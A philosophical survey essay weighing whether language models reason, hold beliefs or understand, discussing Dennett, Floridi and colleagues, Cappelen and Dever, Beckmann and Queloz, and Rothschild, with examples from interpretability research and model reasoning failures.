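On Daniel Dennett's account, we can judge whether a system has beliefs without examining its internal workings. We take the "intentional stance" towards a system when we predict its behaviour from the beliefs and goals it ought to have. Dennett thinks that the system really has beliefs if these predictions are reliable over a wide range of cases. Someone who assumes that the model knows American geography will correctly predict that it answers "Austin". The stance works less well in other cases, such as when Cappelen and Dever gave ChatGPT the puzzle of a farmer who has to get a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river, but said that his boat could hold everything. ChatGPT still took the items across one at a time. Dennett's critics object that Block's machine would meet his standard for having beliefs if anyone could build it.

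Most people who know the answer to the Dallas question give it at once, without thinking that one fact supports another. If taking one fact to support another has to be an explicit thought, these answers are not inferences, and neither are most of the conclusions people reach in a day. If it can be tacit, as when someone would withdraw the answer on learning that Dallas was in Oklahoma, a network might do it too. The other accounts count the quick human answer as an inference if the person worked it out rather than remembered it.

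### A stochastic core with an abductive surface

Floridi and colleagues place language models somewhere between an ordinary random process and a person looking for the best explanation. In one example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions a weak battery and thick engine oil, then picks the battery. They argue that the model has produced probable sentences about cars and that its final choice copies the way people usually end such answers, whereas a mechanic would have compared the two explanations.

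Floridi and colleagues reply to five objections. The first is that any comparison with abduction gives the models too much credit. They answer that it is only an analogy, though a systematic one, because the models learned from human explanations. The second is that models sometimes do better than people on reasoning tests. They reply that the models may resemble a student who has seen many worked examples and fails when the format changes. The third is that models have no knowledge of causes. They answer that smoke and fire appear together in texts so often that a model can handle many causal questions without any experience of either. The fourth is that the output is often incoherent, to which they reply that capable models have become much more coherent with more data and greater size. The last is that their analysis covers only models that complete text. They respond that this still includes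 GPT-5.1, because its hidden working also consists of tokens. They add that a future model with a separate engine for abduction would confirm that present models lack one.

The evidence is mixed on the prediction made in the reply about test scores. Models have failed math problems when someone added an irrelevant remark about small kiwis, but they have also solved problems that had no published solution. The reply about GPT-5.1 describes the form of the output but doesn't explain how the network chooses each token.

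Calling the core "stochastic" is also a weaker argument against reasoning than it seems. Given the same text, a network computes the same probabilities each time, apart from small rounding differences. Chance enters afterwards, when the software picks a token, and the software can be set to always pick the most probable one. Floridi and colleagues call the process stochastic even then, because training started from random parameters. But they also note that whether something is random can depend on how we describe it. If Jones wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss comes up heads, his clothes look random to anyone who doesn't know about the coin. Similarly, we can learn little about the network's computation from the random choice that follows it.

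Their conclusion would follow if the model never represented rival explanations or compared how well they fit, which researchers can test. Beckmann and Queloz mention that Anthropic has identified circuits that Claude uses to generate medical diagnoses, and diagnosis is a standard example of abduction. If such a circuit ranks one disease above another because that disease fits the symptoms better, the model is doing at least part of what the mechanic does.

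### The whole hog

Cappelen and Dever defend the opposite extreme, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and plans. They start by observing that it understands and answers questions. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about the topic, and that whatever it knows, it also believes. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions and goals. Anything that can choose actions and answers to meet its goals, they conclude, can reason. They treat each step as good evidence for the next rather than a definition of it, so they don't call themselves functionalists. They leave consciousness out of their book because they consider it too hard a question.

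One argument holds that reasoning mistakes don't show that a model lacks a mind, since eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, and we don't doubt that they have minds. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection. It is a weaker reply to arguments based on the pattern of a model's mistakes, which can be evidence of how the model got its correct answers. For example, a child who can decode a message when its letters are shifted by three places, but not by two, has probably memorised something.

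Cappelen and Dever put people's reliability at detecting minds at well over 99%, because we hardly ever mistake something like a refrigerator for a thinker. But refrigerators don't talk, and until recently almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so we had little practice at telling fluent speech from thought. Cappelen and Dever reply that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people only briefly, whereas people have now talked with current models at great length. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with them that traditional philosophy of language is modeled too closely on human beings, but also holds that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic assumptions.

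Cappelen and Dever argue that interpretability research cannot by itself establish or refute reasoning. Suppose Claude is asked how many results are possible in a race between four people if exactly two tie. There are 6 ways to choose the pair and 6 ways to order the pair and the other two runners, so the answer is 6 × 6 = 36. If Claude just writes "36", they think we don't have to find the multiplication inside it before we say that it reasoned. Similarly, a speaker might form her sentences with quick shortcuts that a separate part of her brain had earlier corrected against the rules of grammar. She would be following those rules, although a scan of her brain while she spoke would find only the shortcuts. They add that the corrections could even come from other people.

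This standard seems too permissive. Block's programmers also checked every reply in the table, so his machine might count as following the rules of sensible conversation. Someone who shares Block's verdict on the machine therefore has a reason to require that the system do at least some of the work when it answers.

Their argument that internal findings are not sufficient is stronger. Researchers are the ones who label a feature "Texas" or "dog snout". If the nerve cells that fire when you think of Aristotle happened to form the shape of Argentina, you wouldn't be thinking of Argentina. Interventions partly answer this, because they identify a state by its effects rather than by how it looks to a researcher. They can't settle whether the state refers to Texas, because that depends on one's theory of reference.

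### Understanding in degrees

Beckmann and Queloz discuss understanding, which they define as grasping connections, and distinguish three forms of it. A model has conceptual understanding when one feature unites different descriptions of the same thing, as one does for the Golden Gate Bridge. It understands the state of the world when it connects such features into facts and tracks changes to them, as Othello-GPT does with its board. It has principled understanding when it replaces memorised cases with a procedure that covers them all. Their main example of this is the small network that learned to add on a clock face.

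Beckmann and Queloz hold that this network meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. Those conditions may be too easy to meet, since a pocket calculator also covers endless sums with one procedure. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network discovered its procedure, while the calculator's was built in by engineers. That answer would make understanding depend partly on a system's history, so two devices that work in exactly the same way could differ in what they understand. Beckmann and Queloz also note that the network's procedure is fixed once training ends, so its success doesn't show whether a model can find a new principle while solving a new problem.

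The most useful part of their proposal is to ask which mechanism a model uses for a particular task, rather than whether language models as a class understand. They expect the same model to contain sophisticated mechanisms, memorised passages and crude shortcuts. The question about reasoning can also be asked task by task. For example, Claude may work out the capital of the state containing Dallas but recite the capital of France from memory.

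### Facts, words and standards

Some of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Rothschild says that a system reasons across domains if it regularly draws reasonable conclusions on most of the subjects people reason about, and does so by more than memorisation or something close to it. For example, he asked GPT-4o what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. His standard is deliberately low, and he accepts that the models he discussed were weak at careful logic and long arguments. Floridi and colleagues accept that models recombine what they have learned in new ways and often reach sensible conclusions, but they call this statistical inference and say that it only looks like reasoning. Højer would drop the word "reasoning" and discuss properties that researchers can measure instead.

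The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing such disputes by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "reasoning", Rothschild would still disagree with Floridi and colleagues about how well models handle unfamiliar problems. That is a factual question, and the answer may vary between models and from year to year. Cappelen and Dever would still disagree with Floridi and colleagues about whether ChatGPT believes that Paris is the capital of France. More experiments might not settle this, because the two sides disagree about what would count as evidence of belief. Millière and Buckner trace many disputes about language models to similar disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

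People can also agree on the facts but choose different standards because they have different purposes. A doctor who uses a model to check a diagnosis needs its conclusions to stay correct when the same symptoms are listed in a different order or described in different words. An engineer who wants to predict where the model will fail needs to know which intermediate steps it takes. Boghossian's condition matters most when we ask who is responsible for a bad inference, and a model could meet both the doctor's and the engineer's needs without being something we could sensibly blame.
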